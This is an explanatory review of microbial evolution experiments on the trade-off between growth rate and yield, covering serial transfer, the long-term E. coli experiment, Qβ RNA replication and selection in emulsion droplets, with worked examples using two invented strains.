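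Reding-Roman and colleagues came closer to the test that Fink and Manhart recommend, because they built their mutants directly instead of waiting for selection to produce them. *E. coli* normally has seven copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA, a main ingredient of ribosomes. The researchers compared a normal strain with five others that had two to six copies. Strains with fewer copies had higher yields, presumably because they used fewer resources to make ribosomes. Growth rate often peaked at an intermediate number of copies, so in some conditions deleting a few made the bacteria both faster-growing and more efficient. Across the six strains, growth rate and yield were positively correlated at one of the sugar concentrations tested and negatively correlated at another.

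### One lineage as it evolves

Cheng and colleagues tested whether faster growth always lowers yield by selecting eight separate lines of *E. coli* for fast growth in a simple glucose medium. The ancestor grew at 0.7 per hour and the evolved lines at 0.95 to 1.10. Acetate release ranged from the ancestor's level to nearly three times as much and did not correlate with growth rate, although Basan's results had led the researchers to expect the two to rise together. Two lines with growth rates only 3% apart differed in yield by 30%.

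Cheng and colleagues traced the flow of labelled carbon through those two lines. The line with the higher yield took up less glucose, released less acetate and sent more carbon through the reactions that burn it completely. Both lines had the same pathways but used them in different proportions. The mutations in such lines mostly affect how cells regulate their genes, and a few weeks of evolution is too short for new pathways to appear.

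Eight lines with similar growth rates are a weak test for a correlation. With so few lines, the correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The pair of lines is better evidence, because it shows that growth rate alone does not determine yield, even among close relatives after the same selection.

Lineages facing unfamiliar conditions often improve in both growth rate and yield. *Rapid evolutionary adaptation to growth on an ‘unfamiliar’ carbon source* reports on twelve strains before and after they evolved on an unfamiliar food. Ten evolved to grow faster and reach a higher density. The most improved strain grew 78% faster and became more than three times as dense. Across all twelve, the correlation between the two improvements was about 0.7.

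Reding-Roman and colleagues found gains in both growth rate and yield in *E. coli* that evolved for about 60 generations in doxycycline, an antibiotic that slows protein production. After the researchers removed the drug, these bacteria grew faster than their ancestor and reached a higher density, with a maximum nearly three times the ancestor's. The sugar supply was the same, so the higher density meant a higher yield. Lines that evolved in the same medium without the drug grew even faster in drug-free medium but reached lower densities than the drug-evolved lines, so a trade-off did appear between the two evolved groups.

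The strongest evidence of a trade-off emerging during evolution comes from baker's yeast. Jasmin and colleagues (2012) grew replicate populations on limited glucose for 5,000 generations, starting some as haploids (one set of chromosomes) and others as diploids (two sets). In the haploid populations, yield fell over time, and clones that grew faster had lower yields. Both the cloudiness of the cultures and the number of cells declined, so a change in cell size cannot explain the drop in yield. They concluded that the same mutations raised growth rate and lowered yield. The diploid populations lost no yield at first. They became haploid after 1,000 to 3,000 generations, and their yield then fell because the new cells were smaller.

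In a companion study, *Life-history evolution and density-dependent growth in experimental populations of yeast*, Jasmin and Zeyl (2012) took 160 clones from eight glucose-evolved populations, one from each population about every 250 generations, and tested them on a different sugar, galactose. In most populations, later clones grew faster on galactose and had lower yields. When the clones then evolved on galactose for about 120 generations, growth rate generally rose again and yield fell. Growth rate and yield were negatively correlated across all the clones, as the trade-off predicts, but Jasmin and Zeyl found evidence that this correlation came from differences in conditions, not genes. So a negative correlation among strains isn't enough to establish that faster strains are inherently less efficient.

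Selecting for yield gives mixed results too. Bacteria that evolved in separate droplets gained yield but grew more slowly. When yeast evolved the same way, five of six lines gained yield without a matching loss of growth rate (presented at the Lorne Genome Conference, 2018).

### Near the limit and far from it

These results are compatible if most strains perform below their limits. Suppose a species has a highest possible yield at each growth rate, and this limit falls as growth gets faster. A strain at the limit can grow faster only by losing yield, but a mutation in a strain below it can improve both, for example by stopping the cell from making a protein it doesn't need.

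The invented strains F and E can serve as two points on such a limit. A straight line through them gives

highest possible yield = 3.5 − 2.5 × growth rate

Now suppose that F evolved from a poorly adapted ancestor in three steps.

| Stage | Growth rate (per hour) | Yield | Highest possible yield at that growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| After the first mutation | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
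| After the second mutation | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| After the third mutation (strain F) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two mutations raise both growth rate and yield. The second brings the lineage to the limit, so the third can increase growth rate only by lowering yield. A researcher who measured only the ancestor and F would find that both traits had improved and miss the trade-off in the last step.

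Comparisons between strains can mislead in the same way. Strain E grows at 0.8 per hour with a yield of 1.5. E and F are both at the limit, and the faster one is less efficient. But if the sample also includes the ancestor and the strain with one mutation, the correlation between growth rate and yield across the four is about +0.3. The two poorly adapted strains have both low growth rates and low yields, which hides the trade-off between E and F. This would explain Novak's results. Clones from one population share most of their history, so they are probably about equally far from the limit, while separate populations may not be.

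In *Trusting the hand that feeds*, the correlation between growth rate and yield changed sign as 16 types of simulated microbe evolved over 800 rounds of serial transfer, with three runs for each type. At the start, types that grew faster also tended to have higher yields, and growth rate accounted for 32% of the variation in yield. By the end, faster types tended to have lower yields, and growth rate accounted for 54% of the variation. Most types had first improved on both measures until they reached a limit where more of one meant less of the other, then moved along that limit until they were either fast or high-yielding.

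If every strain that improves in both growth rate and yield is explained as having been "far from its limit", no experiment could disprove the trade-off. The trade-off can be tested only if someone can estimate the limit without using those strains.

Baldazzi and colleagues built a protein-budget model of *E. coli*, set its values from measurements of one reference strain, and calculated growth rate and yield for around 100,000 ways of dividing the protein. On glucose, model cells growing at the same rate could have different yields, up to a maximum. That maximum rose with growth rate up to 0.4 per hour and fell beyond that. No cell in the model grew faster than 1.1 per hour.

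All of the measured strains growing in batches on glucose fell inside the cloud, but the cloud is wide, so this test is less demanding than it seems. The best strains came close to the cloud's edge, which is stronger evidence for the model. The fastest laboratory-evolved lines grew at just over 1.0 per hour, and the strain with the highest yield, 0.81, was close to the maximum the model allows at its growth rate. The reference strain had a yield of only 0.50 and was well below the edge, as were many of its mutants, so these strains have room to improve in both growth rate and yield.

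In this model, the trade-off at the edge arises because making the extra protein needed for faster growth uses carbon. It does not depend on cells switching to fermentation, and the fastest-growing cells relied less on fermentation than the reference strain did. Basan's explanation therefore accounts for what one strain does as it grows faster, but it may not explain what ultimately limits the species.

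The highest yield possible at a given growth rate may also differ between strains. When Baldazzi and colleagues tried to reproduce the fast and efficient strain NCM3722 in their model, they could do so only with more sugar-processing enzyme than the real cells contain. The mismatch disappeared once they let enzyme speeds vary up to twofold. NCM3722 evidently gets more work out of each enzyme, perhaps by regulating enzyme activity.

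A 2026 paper, *On the conditions for shifts in metabolic strategies*, reaches a similar conclusion about single strains. Slow-growing cells keep a reserve of protein that does not contribute to current growth, such as proteins for importing other foods or surviving stress. To grow faster, they can draw on this reserve and keep using the carbon-efficient route. Faster growth requires a more wasteful route only when the reserve runs out.

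Cheng's pair of lines grew at almost the same rate, but one had a 30% higher yield. The other was therefore below the limit and could in principle have gained yield without slowing down. Selection for speed favours the highest growth rate, but not the highest yield possible at that rate, so even very fast strains can waste more food than their speed requires.

### Defenders and sceptics

MacLean (2008), in *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations*, argues that the trade-off is a real constraint on evolution, supported by both comparisons between species and laboratory experiments. MacLean attributes it partly to thermodynamics, which affects every metabolic pathway, and partly to a source that is specific to each pathway and depends on a population's evolutionary history. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States*, a 2015 review, also reports growing evidence for a trade-off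 in whole cells, and cites Jasmin's yeast among its examples.

*Metabolic shifts* describes a comparison of yeast species that forms part of MacLean's evidence. Species that consumed glucose faster had lower biomass yields, and no species combined high consumption with high yield. This again compares yield with uptake. Growth rate is uptake times yield, so if the species all grew at about the same rate, those with higher uptake would necessarily have lower yields. The absence of species with both high uptake and high yield is more informative, because such a species would grow very fast. It suggests an upper limit on growth rate, but it doesn't show that faster-growing species were less efficient.

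Fink and Manhart are more sceptical. They report in their review that trade-offs between growth traits occur among closely related strains but are not widespread, and that tests for a conflict between growth rate and yield have had mixed results. One reason they give is that a trade-off in single metabolic pathways need not carry over to whole populations. Another is that researchers have often treated different kinds of genetic variation as the same.

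The second point, which applies to Novak's clones, is that selection can create a negative correlation between two traits even where cells face no constraint. If both traits help a clone compete, clones that are poor at both die out, and a clone that is excellent at both takes over. While several clones coexist, they therefore tend to be strong in one trait and weak in the other. This explanation works less well for growth rate and yield than for, say, growth rate and the delay before growth begins, because a clone in a shared flask gets no private benefit from a higher yield. Novak's third test is therefore still reasonable evidence of a real conflict, though from only a few populations.

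When growth rate and yield do rise together, the microbe may do worse in other conditions or on traits the researchers did not set out to measure. The drug-evolved *E. coli* took about twice as long as their ancestor to start growing in fresh medium. They had also lost a stretch of DNA that helps them withstand stress and form biofilms, the layers in which bacteria live on surfaces. In the 2009 yeast study, strains that did well on sugar did poorly on ethanol.

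Some of the disagreement is about what the trade-off means. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity*, a 2010 review, says that thermodynamics must force a trade-off between growth rate and yield at some limit, but that experiments do not always find one. Both can be true. The evidence supports a ceiling on the combinations of growth rate and yield that a species can reach, but not a rule that faster strains have lower yields.

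Modellers often use the stronger version. *Eco‐Evolutionary Optimality in Soil Organic Matter Models* (2025) describes the contrast between fast, inefficient microbes and slow, efficient ones as a classic assumption in models of soil carbon, although some newer models add other traits, such as tolerance of stress. The assumption is correct for strains like F and E, which are both at the limit, and competition between them favours either speed or efficiency at the expense of the other. But in a population that is still adapting to its surroundings, the next successful mutant may be both faster and more efficient.

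## What does serial transfer in a shared flask select for?

When strains F and E share a flask, F takes over, because both run out of food at the same time and E never gets to use what it saves. F's advantage compounds with each transfer to fresh medium. Serial transfer also favours microbes that start growing soon after each transfer and, in some conditions, those that survive until the next one.

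### Why yield drops out

Suppose each strain grows at a constant rate until the food is gone. After T hours, F has multiplied by exp(μF × T) and E by exp(μE × T), where μF and μE are their growth rates. Dividing one by the other gives the change in the ratio of F to E:

ratio at the end = ratio at the start × exp[(μF − μE) × T]

T is the time at which the food runs out. It follows from a second equation:

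food supplied = (new biomass of F / yield of F) + (new biomass of E / yield of E)

Yield appears only in the second equation. A strain with a higher yield makes the food last longer for both strains, but this doesn't change which of them gains on the other. Manhart and Shakhnovich (2018) analyze a similar model for any number of strains that share one food in *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource*.

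A mixed culture that starts with equal amounts of F and E takes about 5 hours to grow a hundredfold, so the ratio of F to E rises by a factor of exp(0.2 × 5), or about 2.7. The table shows a culture that starts with half a unit of each strain. In each round, the culture gets 100 units of food, and the experimenter then moves a hundredth of the culture to the next flask.

| Round | F's share of biomass at the end | Total biomass at the end |
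|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 111 |
| 2 | 88% | 105 |
| 3 | 95% | 103 |
| 4 | 98% | 102 |
| 5 | 99% | 101 |

E alone would still reach 151 units every round. F gains on E fastest when F is rare, by a factor of about 3.2 per round, because a flask that is nearly all E takes 5.8 hours to grow a hundredfold. With daily transfers, the descendants of one F cell among five million E cells would typically make up half the culture after about two weeks.

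E's efficiency even helps F slightly. If E had grown at the same speed but with F's yield, the food in the first round would have run out about 6 minutes earlier. In those extra 6 minutes the culture makes nearly 10 units of biomass, and F makes 77% of them because by then it is more abundant than E and still growing faster.

Biologists call this a tragedy of the commons, a phrase the ecologist Garrett Hardin popularized in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all herders. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the loss of grass, so they keep adding cows until the pasture fails. In the flask, a cell that eats quickly keeps all of its extra growth, while the loss of food affects every cell. The population ends up smaller, but a cell that ate more slowly would only leave more food for its competitors.

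Selection for faster growth does not necessarily lower yield. Lin, Manhart and Amir (2020), in *Evolution of microbial growth traits under serial dilution*, simulated thousands of rounds in which mutations changed growth rate, yield and the delay before growth independently. Growth rate rose and the delay shortened in every simulation, but average yield showed no trend. Yield should fall only if the mutations that speed up growth also tend to lower it. In a strain below its limit, one mutation can improve both growth rate and yield, so serial transfer could raise yield as a by-product.

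### Starting sooner

After a transfer, microbes usually need time to adjust before they grow at full speed. Microbiologists call this delay the lag time. A strain with a lag of L hours grows for T − L hours instead of T, so a short lag can make up for slow growth. For a mutant that differs only slightly from its ancestor, Lin and colleagues give the gain per round as

s ≈ γ × ln D − ω

Here s is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of mutant to ancestor changes, γ is the mutant's proportional advantage in growth rate, and ω is the mutant's extra lag multiplied by the ancestor's growth rate. The dilution factor D is 100 if the experimenter transfers a hundredth of the culture.

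With a dilution factor of 100, ln D is 4.6. A mutant that grows 1% faster than its ancestor then has an s of 0.046, so the ratio of mutants to ancestors rises by nearly 5% per round. If the ancestor grows at 1.0 per hour, a mutant that starts growing 2.8 minutes sooner gains the same advantage.

Larger dilutions make growth rate matter more because the culture grows for longer. The table shows how much later strain F could start growing than strain E and still finish level with it.

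| Dilution factor | Growing time F needs (hours) | Growing time E needs (hours) | Delay that cancels F's advantage (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 35 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 138 |

Real microbes do evolve shorter lags. According to *Toward a Functional Genetics of Adaptation* (Kassen, 2026), only a handful of experiments have measured lag, growth rate and final density together, and lag shortened in all of them. Growth rate and final density changed less consistently. In one case, *E. coli* that had to resume growth on lactose after starvation cut its lag from about 10 hours to 4. The mutations disabled a gene that normally keeps the lactose enzymes switched off, so the cells already had the enzymes when the sugar arrived.

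Yield can matter indirectly if the experimenter starts every round with the same number of cells, instead of diluting by the same factor. A culture with a higher yield then multiplies more before the food runs out, which gives growth rate more weight relative to lag. Two strains can coexist this way, as Manhart, Adkar and Shakhnovich (2016) show in *Tradeoffs between microbial growth phases lead to frequency-dependent and non-transitive selection*. This can happen when a mutant has a shorter lag and a higher yield than its ancestor but grows more slowly. While the mutant is rare, the ancestor uses up the food early, so the mutant's head start outweighs its slower growth. Once the mutant is common, the food lasts longer and the ancestor has time to catch up.

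However, a strain that both starts later and grows more slowly can't win in this model, whatever its yield. Lin and colleagues point out that with a fixed dilution factor, even the indirect effect disappears, because every culture has to grow by the same factor to recover.

Competitions between pairs of strains can be a poor guide to what happens when three or more grow together. Manhart and Shakhnovich describe a strain that grows slowly and has a low yield but starts early. It beats each of two rivals separately because it eats much of the food before they start growing. When all three start in equal numbers, the low-yield strain makes up a third of the initial culture instead of half, so the food lasts longer. The rivals' higher yield helps them only because they also grow faster and can use the extra time.

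### Copying RNA in a test tube

Selection for fast copying works on molecules as well as cells. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) applied serial transfer to the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. They put the RNA in a tube with the enzyme that copies it and the four building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a new tube with fresh enzyme and building blocks. Over 74 transfers they shortened the rounds in steps from 20 minutes to 5, so that the fastest-copying molecules would supply most of each new round.

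The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. Qβ normally needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme, but the researchers supplied the enzyme, and RNA copied just as well without a coat, so those genes only made copying take longer.

Mills and colleagues compared the two versions with enough RNA present to keep the enzyme fully occupied. The enzyme made RNA 2.6 times as fast from the short version as from the original. Because each short copy was 17% of the original length, new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast (2.6 / 0.17). The delay before copying reached full speed also fell, from 6 minutes to 1.5.

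The experiment shows how much a replicator can lose when its surroundings supply everything it needs except speed. The RNA lost its ability to make a virus, and nothing in the tube selected for keeping it. But speed and the number of copies per unit of material rose together, so this isn't an example of fast growth wasting food. A shorter molecule takes fewer building blocks, so the same supply could make about six times as many copies.

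In *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) then cut the supply of CTP, the building block for the letter C in RNA, to 2% and later 1% of the normal amount. The variants that took over copied faster. At the lowest supply, the number of molecules doubled every 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for a variant that had evolved with normal supplies. Measurements detected no reduction in the RNA's length or C content, though either change could also have been an adaptation to the shortage.

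The new variants also copied faster when any of the other three building blocks was scarce. Levisohn and Spiegelman suggest that the RNA may have changed shape in a way that helped the enzyme work with dilute building blocks. Scarcity had favoured molecules that copied quickly from a poor supply, but they didn't use less of it per copy.

### What changed in the LTEE

The LTEE has used the same daily routine since 1988. Researchers move 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, as Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. The medium contains 25 micrograms of glucose per millilitre, which is low by laboratory standards. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, in about 6.6 doublings, until the glucose runs out at roughly 50 million cells per millilitre. They then go without glucose until the next transfer.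 Cells that stick to the glass gain no advantage, because they are not transferred.

Lenski chose a low glucose level partly to keep waste products dilute. Strains that feed on each other's waste can coexist, and a strain's success may then depend on how common it is, which makes competition harder to measure. Such strains evolved in many of the populations anyway. Their effects have usually been small compared with the overall improvement since 1988, so competition for one food is a reasonable approximation.

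*Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* (Lenski and Travisano, 1995) reports that all twelve populations evolved larger cells and became better competitors during the first 10,000 generations. Lenski and Travisano measured competitive success by growing evolved bacteria in the same flask as the ancestor and comparing how fast each multiplied. Most of the change came in the first 2,000 generations, and progress then seemed to level off. The bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations, but more slowly. By then, according to *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States*, the data fitted a curve with no upper limit better than one that approaches a maximum.

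The bacteria in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) now grow faster and produce fewer cells from each day's medium, but more total biomass, according to van Raay's (2021) summary in *Microbes in Space*. Biomass increased because the cells are much larger. The LTEE therefore clearly shows a fall in numerical yield, the number of cells produced, but not in biomass yield.

Van Raay gives two reasons why faster growth did not waste food. The ancestor was probably far from the limit on growth rate and yield in this medium, so mutations could improve both. The evolved bacteria can also grow on some compounds that the ancestor can't use. Measurements of their main sugar-processing reactions show that the evolved bacteria turn glucose into biomass slightly less efficiently than the ancestor did, but growth on the additional compounds more than makes up for the loss.

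Larger cell size may itself be useful under serial transfer. Kassen suggests that larger cells carry more material into the next flask, which would help them restart growth quickly. A strain that made more, smaller cells from the same biomass would have no built-in advantage in a shared flask, because how much it gains on its competitors depends on how many times it multiplies before the food runs out. When van Raay's group moved LTEE bacteria into droplets, where the number of descendants does matter, the bacteria evolved smaller cells.

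One population also evolved the ability to eat citrate, which is in the medium and helps the bacteria take up iron. None of the other eleven had done so by 75,000 generations. Extra biomass made from citrate isn't evidence that a strain uses glucose more efficiently.

### How long the food stays plentiful

"Abundant-resource" is an accurate label for Spiegelman's experiments under standard conditions. A standard tube in the 1969 study held enough building blocks for about 130 micrograms of RNA, and 30 minutes of copying used just over 1% of them. The molecules could run short of free enzyme but were unlikely to run short of building blocks. Food also stays plentiful for cells if they are transferred early. The experimenter then decides when each round ends, so yield no longer affects even the length of the round.

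Each day in the LTEE, the bacteria grow until the glucose runs out, then go without it until the next transfer. Lin and colleagues use a lag of 100 minutes and a doubling time of one hour in their simulations, as rough values for *E. coli*. With those values, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 hours after the lag, so the glucose would run out a little over 8 hours after the transfer. The bacteria would then spend nearly 16 hours of every day without it. Faster-growing descendants finish the glucose sooner and go without it for longer.

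Glucose is plentiful for most of the time the cells are growing. Because the population doubles each hour, it eats about half of the glucose in the last hour of growth and about three quarters in the last two. The glucose then runs out quickly, so the cells spend little time growing on very dilute glucose. Serial transfer therefore selects only weakly for affinity, the trait that matters most in a chemostat.

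Selection in the LTEE therefore favors faster growth even though the food runs out every day. The basic result requires F and E to share a food supply and stop growing at the same time, and a flask that starts with little food meets both conditions. The long wait for more food isn't needed for this result, but it gives selection a chance to act on survival.

### When starvation kills

The simple model assumes that no cells die after the food runs out. If they do, the change in the ratio over a 24-hour day becomes

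exp[(μF − μE) × T − (dF − dE) × (24 − T)]

where dF and dE are the death rates of the two strains during starvation. In an equal mixture of F and E, growth lasts about 5 hours and starvation 19. F's faster growth contributes 1.0 to the exponent. If F's death rate is higher than E's by 0.053 per hour, starvation subtracts the same amount and neither strain gains. A larger difference would let E win, but because it survives better, not because of its higher yield. Lenski reports little or no death in the LTEE after the glucose runs out, though longer gaps between transfers or a different species could change that.

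Death affected the outcome in *Trusting the hand that feeds*, a 2019 simulation of serial transfer by van Dijk and colleagues. At the end of each simulated day, the program removed about nine tenths of the cells and renewed the food. Repeat runs from the same ancestor could end differently, one with fast growth and another with high yield. Four of the 48 populations died out after using up their food too quickly.

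The program mixed all the cells and food continuously, so no cell had food to itself, yet high yield still sometimes won. Three other features of the set-up can explain this. A cell had to reach a minimum size before it could divide. Cells shrank steadily unless they kept making new material, and died if they became too small. Each day also had a fixed length, so populations that grew faster finished their food earlier and then waited longer for the day to end.

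These rules favored two ways of surviving each day. In the fast-growing populations, cells used as much food as possible and were barely large enough to survive the next transfer. In the high-yield populations, cells stayed large enough to divide as soon as fresh food arrived. Keeping material inside the cell could be an advantage because other cells couldn't use it, whereas all the cells shared the food in the flask.

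Fast and slow lineages sometimes coexisted in one population. In one run, the faster lineage had a death rate of about 0.048 per time step and the slower one about 0.015. Over 25 time steps without births, about 29% of the faster lineage would survive, compared with 69% of the slower one. The faster lineage's share of the population rose early in the day and fell again later.

"Yield" in the simulation meant the total volume of all the cells during a day, not the biomass they made per unit of food. A population could have a high yield by this measure if its cells stayed alive and large, even if it used food no more efficiently. The simulation therefore shows that serial transfer can favour restraint when starvation is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that a shared flask can favour biomass yield. According to the paper, the LTEE populations have not so far divided into fast and high-yield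 types.

Selection preserved the microbes' ability to survive without food only for the time between transfers. When the researchers stopped the transfers, the evolved populations died out soon after the next feeding was due, while their ancestors lasted much longer.

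## What happens when each founder gets its own food?

If each founder cell has a private food supply, strain E leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as strain F in every round and takes over despite growing more slowly. Microbiologists have tested this by growing bacteria and yeast in millions of tiny droplets. Cells that evolve in droplets leave more descendants, but this is often partly because they get smaller.

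### Making and breaking droplets

Glucose doesn't dissolve in the oil that surrounds the droplets, so it can't move from one droplet to another. One round of the method has five steps:

1. Dilute the culture in fresh medium until it contains far fewer cells than there will be droplets.
2. Add oil and a surfactant, a soap-like substance that stops droplets from merging, and shake hard for a few minutes.
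3. Leave the droplets, usually for about a day, while the cells inside use up their food.
4. Add a chemical that breaks the droplets, so that all the cells end up in one pool of liquid.
5. Estimate how many cells the pool contains, dilute it again and make new droplets.

Barrick Lab's *Using Emulsions to Select by Yield*, a protocol for *E. coli*, starts each round with 0.3 millilitres of medium containing about 60,000 cells. It divides the medium into about a million droplets, averaging 80 micrometres across, so most droplets contain no cells.

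Shaking also makes droplets of very different sizes, from 30 to 110 micrometres across in this protocol, so the largest hold about 50 times as much food as the smallest. A founder that lands in a large droplet leaves many descendants whatever its yield. This luck affects all strains alike and mostly averages out over thousands of droplets, but it makes selection less sensitive to small differences in yield.

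### When E beats F

Suppose each droplet holds 100 units of food, and the cells of F and E are the same size. One F founder grows into 101 cells and one E founder into 151. When the experimenter pools the droplets, the ratio of E to F has risen by a factor of 1.5. From an equal start, E makes up 60% of the cells after one transfer, 88% after five and 98% after ten. If E started as one cell in a million, it would typically take about 34 transfers to reach half the population.

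E gains this much only if the droplets have time to run out of food. If the experimenter breaks the droplets early, F has made more cells and E has not finished its food.

| Hours before transfer | Cells from one F founder | Cells from one E founder | Change in the ratio of E to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 25 | × 0.45 |
| 5 | 101 | 55 | × 0.54 |
| 6 | 101 | 122 | × 1.2 |
| 24 | 101 | 151 | × 1.5 |

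A daily transfer leaves plenty of time for both strains.

E also loses its advantage if founders often share droplets. In a droplet that starts with one F and one E, the two compete for the same food, as they would in a shared flask, and F makes about 80 cells while E makes about 33. If every droplet started with exactly two founders paired at random, F would win from any starting mixture.

Experimenters can't place cells one by one in millions of droplets, so they rely on dilution. If cells land at random in droplets of equal size, the number per droplet follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. With an average of λ cells per droplet, counting the empty ones, the share of occupied droplets that have a single founder is

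single-founder share = λ / (e^λ − 1)

At λ = 0.2 this is 0.2/0.221, or about 90%, but 82% of the droplets are empty. The table also shows E's gain per transfer in an equal mixture of E and F, again with 100 units of food per droplet and enough time to use it all.

| Average founders per droplet (λ) | Occupied droplets with a single founder | Change in the ratio of E to F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | × 1.45 |
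| 0.2 | 90% | × 1.4 |
| 1 | 58% | × 1.15 |
| 2 | 31% | × 0.9 |
| 3 | 16% | × 0.8 |

E can therefore tolerate some sharing. In this example F starts to win once the average passes about 1.6 founders per droplet.

### More energy from each sugar molecule

Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, used droplets to select for yield in *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that dairies use to sour milk. It normally ferments glucose almost entirely to lactate, but in the droplets, mutants evolved that ferment it to a mixture of products. According to Bangalore Govindaraju (2026), in *Microbial Growth in Microcompartments*, this change raises the energy gained from two ATP per glucose to three. If biomass rose in proportion to ATP, yield would go up by half, which happens to be the difference between strains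 F and E.

The mutations changed how the bacteria take up glucose. The mutants produced more cells and more biomass from the same sugar but grew more slowly, so this is a real trade-off between growth rate and yield. According to *The art of strain improvement of industrial lactic acid bacteria*, the mutants also lost the ability to ferment lactose, the main sugar in milk, which the droplets did not test. Companies that sell dairy cultures would like more biomass from their medium, but these mutants are of little use to them because they can't sour milk.

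Bachmann's group evolved several closely related strains and found that growth rate and biomass yield formed an apparent Pareto front, a boundary like the line through F and E. The front is only apparent because it is based on the evolved strains themselves. More transfers, or a different starting strain, might have produced bacteria beyond it.

A simpler test is to mix a fast strain with an efficient one and see which becomes more common. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* (McCully, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports this test with an ordinary strain of *L. lactis* and a slower but more efficient strain that lacked the gene for an enzyme that makes lactate. When the mixture grew in droplets, the efficient strain became more common, as the arithmetic for E and F predicts.

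### Reversing the LTEE

Van Raay asked whether giving each founder its own food could reverse the fall in cell number in the LTEE, and whether a longer history of selection for fast growth would make the reversal harder. Bacteria with a longer history might have fewer useful mutations still available, or they might improve faster because their cell number had fallen further.

The experiment used founders from generations 0, 20,000 and 60,000 of one LTEE population. Each founder started three lines in private droplets and three in shared droplets. Occupied private droplets began with an average of 1.12 cells, and shared droplets with almost three. All 18 lines went through 100 daily transfers. The shared droplets served as a control, since their bacteria also had to cope with oil, surfactant and still liquid. The medium contained 40 times as much glucose as the LTEE's, because trial runs had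 shown clearer differences between the founders at that level.

Van Raay dropped four of the 18 lines because they were contaminated. The analysis included six of the eight remaining private-droplet lines, the ones whose sampled bacteria had acquired mutations. It also included one randomly picked shared-droplet line per founder.

All six private-droplet lines produced significantly more cells than their founders. Of the three shared-droplet lines, two produced somewhat more and one somewhat fewer, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The six out of six result is less striking than it sounds, because van Raay had already excluded lines without mutations, which could hardly have improved by evolving. The comparison between treatments is also fairly weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.039 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction.

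As expected, cells became smaller in all six private-droplet lines, significantly so in three, and slightly larger in all three shared-droplet lines. Growing in oil is therefore unlikely to be what shrank the cells.

Three of the six private-droplet lines had mutations affecting the system that *E. coli* uses to import glucose. All three came from the generation-20,000 or generation-60,000 founders. These lines took up glucose more slowly and released less acetate. Across the lines from these two founders, bacteria that used glucose faster also released a larger share of its carbon as waste. Slow uptake is not a handicap in a private droplet, because no competitor can take the glucose first.

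The droplet mutations slow glucose import by damaging parts of the import system, rather than simply reversing changes from the LTEE. One of the earliest and most common LTEE mutations affects a different gene, *pykF*, and probably leaves the cell with more of the fuel that powers glucose import. With the droplet mutations, three of the four lines from the later founders matched or exceeded the cell numbers of the LTEE ancestor. Lines from the ancestor changed much less, perhaps because it already produced many small cells.

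The bacteria from generation 60,000 recovered about as readily as those from generation 20,000, so the experiment didn't clearly support either of van Raay's hypotheses about history. One or a few mutations were enough to undo much of the fall in cell number. But the experiment used only four lines from a single LTEE population, so it could have missed any effect of history that wasn't large.

Van Raay also measured how well the evolved bacteria competed when founders shared droplets. All three shared-droplet lines became better competitors, one of them significantly. Of the six private-droplet lines, three became slightly better competitors and three became worse, one of them significantly. Under a strict trade-off between competitive ability and cell number, all six should have become worse. Van Raay calls the observed pattern misalignment: the mutations that help one trait most tend to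 help the other least, even when they improve both.

Misalignment can look like a trade-off. Suppose an ancestor scores 10 on both competitive ability and cell number. One descendant evolves in shared droplets and scores 14 and 11, while another evolves in private droplets and scores 11 and 14. A line drawn through the two descendants slopes downwards, even though both improved on both measures. Any limit curve drawn through evolved strains, including the one for *L. lactis*, therefore needs a comparison with the ancestors. The *L. lactis* mutants did lose speed as they gained yield, which fits a real trade-off.

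### More cells without better use of food

Droplets select for the number of cells a founder leaves, which depends on two things:

cells per unit of food = biomass per unit of food / biomass per cell

A mutant of F that divides at two thirds of the normal size would gain on F by a factor of 1.5 per transfer, just as E does, without making more living material. If E's cells were 50% larger than F's, E would not gain on F at all. So a rise in cell number alone doesn't show that bacteria use their food better.

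Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, expected droplets to favour *E. coli* that burned its glucose completely. After 53 transfers they examined 90 isolates, looked more closely at five and studied one in detail. That isolate produced 23% more cells than its ancestor. Its cells were 11% smaller, which accounts for slightly more than half of the increase, and it made 9 to 13% more biomass, depending on how they measured it.

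The amount of acetate released per glucose did not change significantly. After another 25 transfers, all 15 isolates the researchers tested still released acetate. The extra biomass came at least partly from repairing a known defect in the laboratory strain, which had trouble making some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The evolved strain also grew 39% faster on glucose, so it improved in both speed and yield, as strains far below their limit often do.

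A cell with its own food supply may keep releasing acetate because, as Rabbers and colleagues point out, *E. coli* can eat the acetate once the glucose is gone. The droplet keeps the acetate in and competitors out, so the founder's descendants can eat it later. Cells also shrink as they switch to acetate, ending up less than half the size they were during fast growth. A large cell that divides into two small ones needs less new material than a cell that first has to double in size, so the acetate produces many cells for its weight. *L. lactis* can't eat the products it releases, so it loses them permanently.

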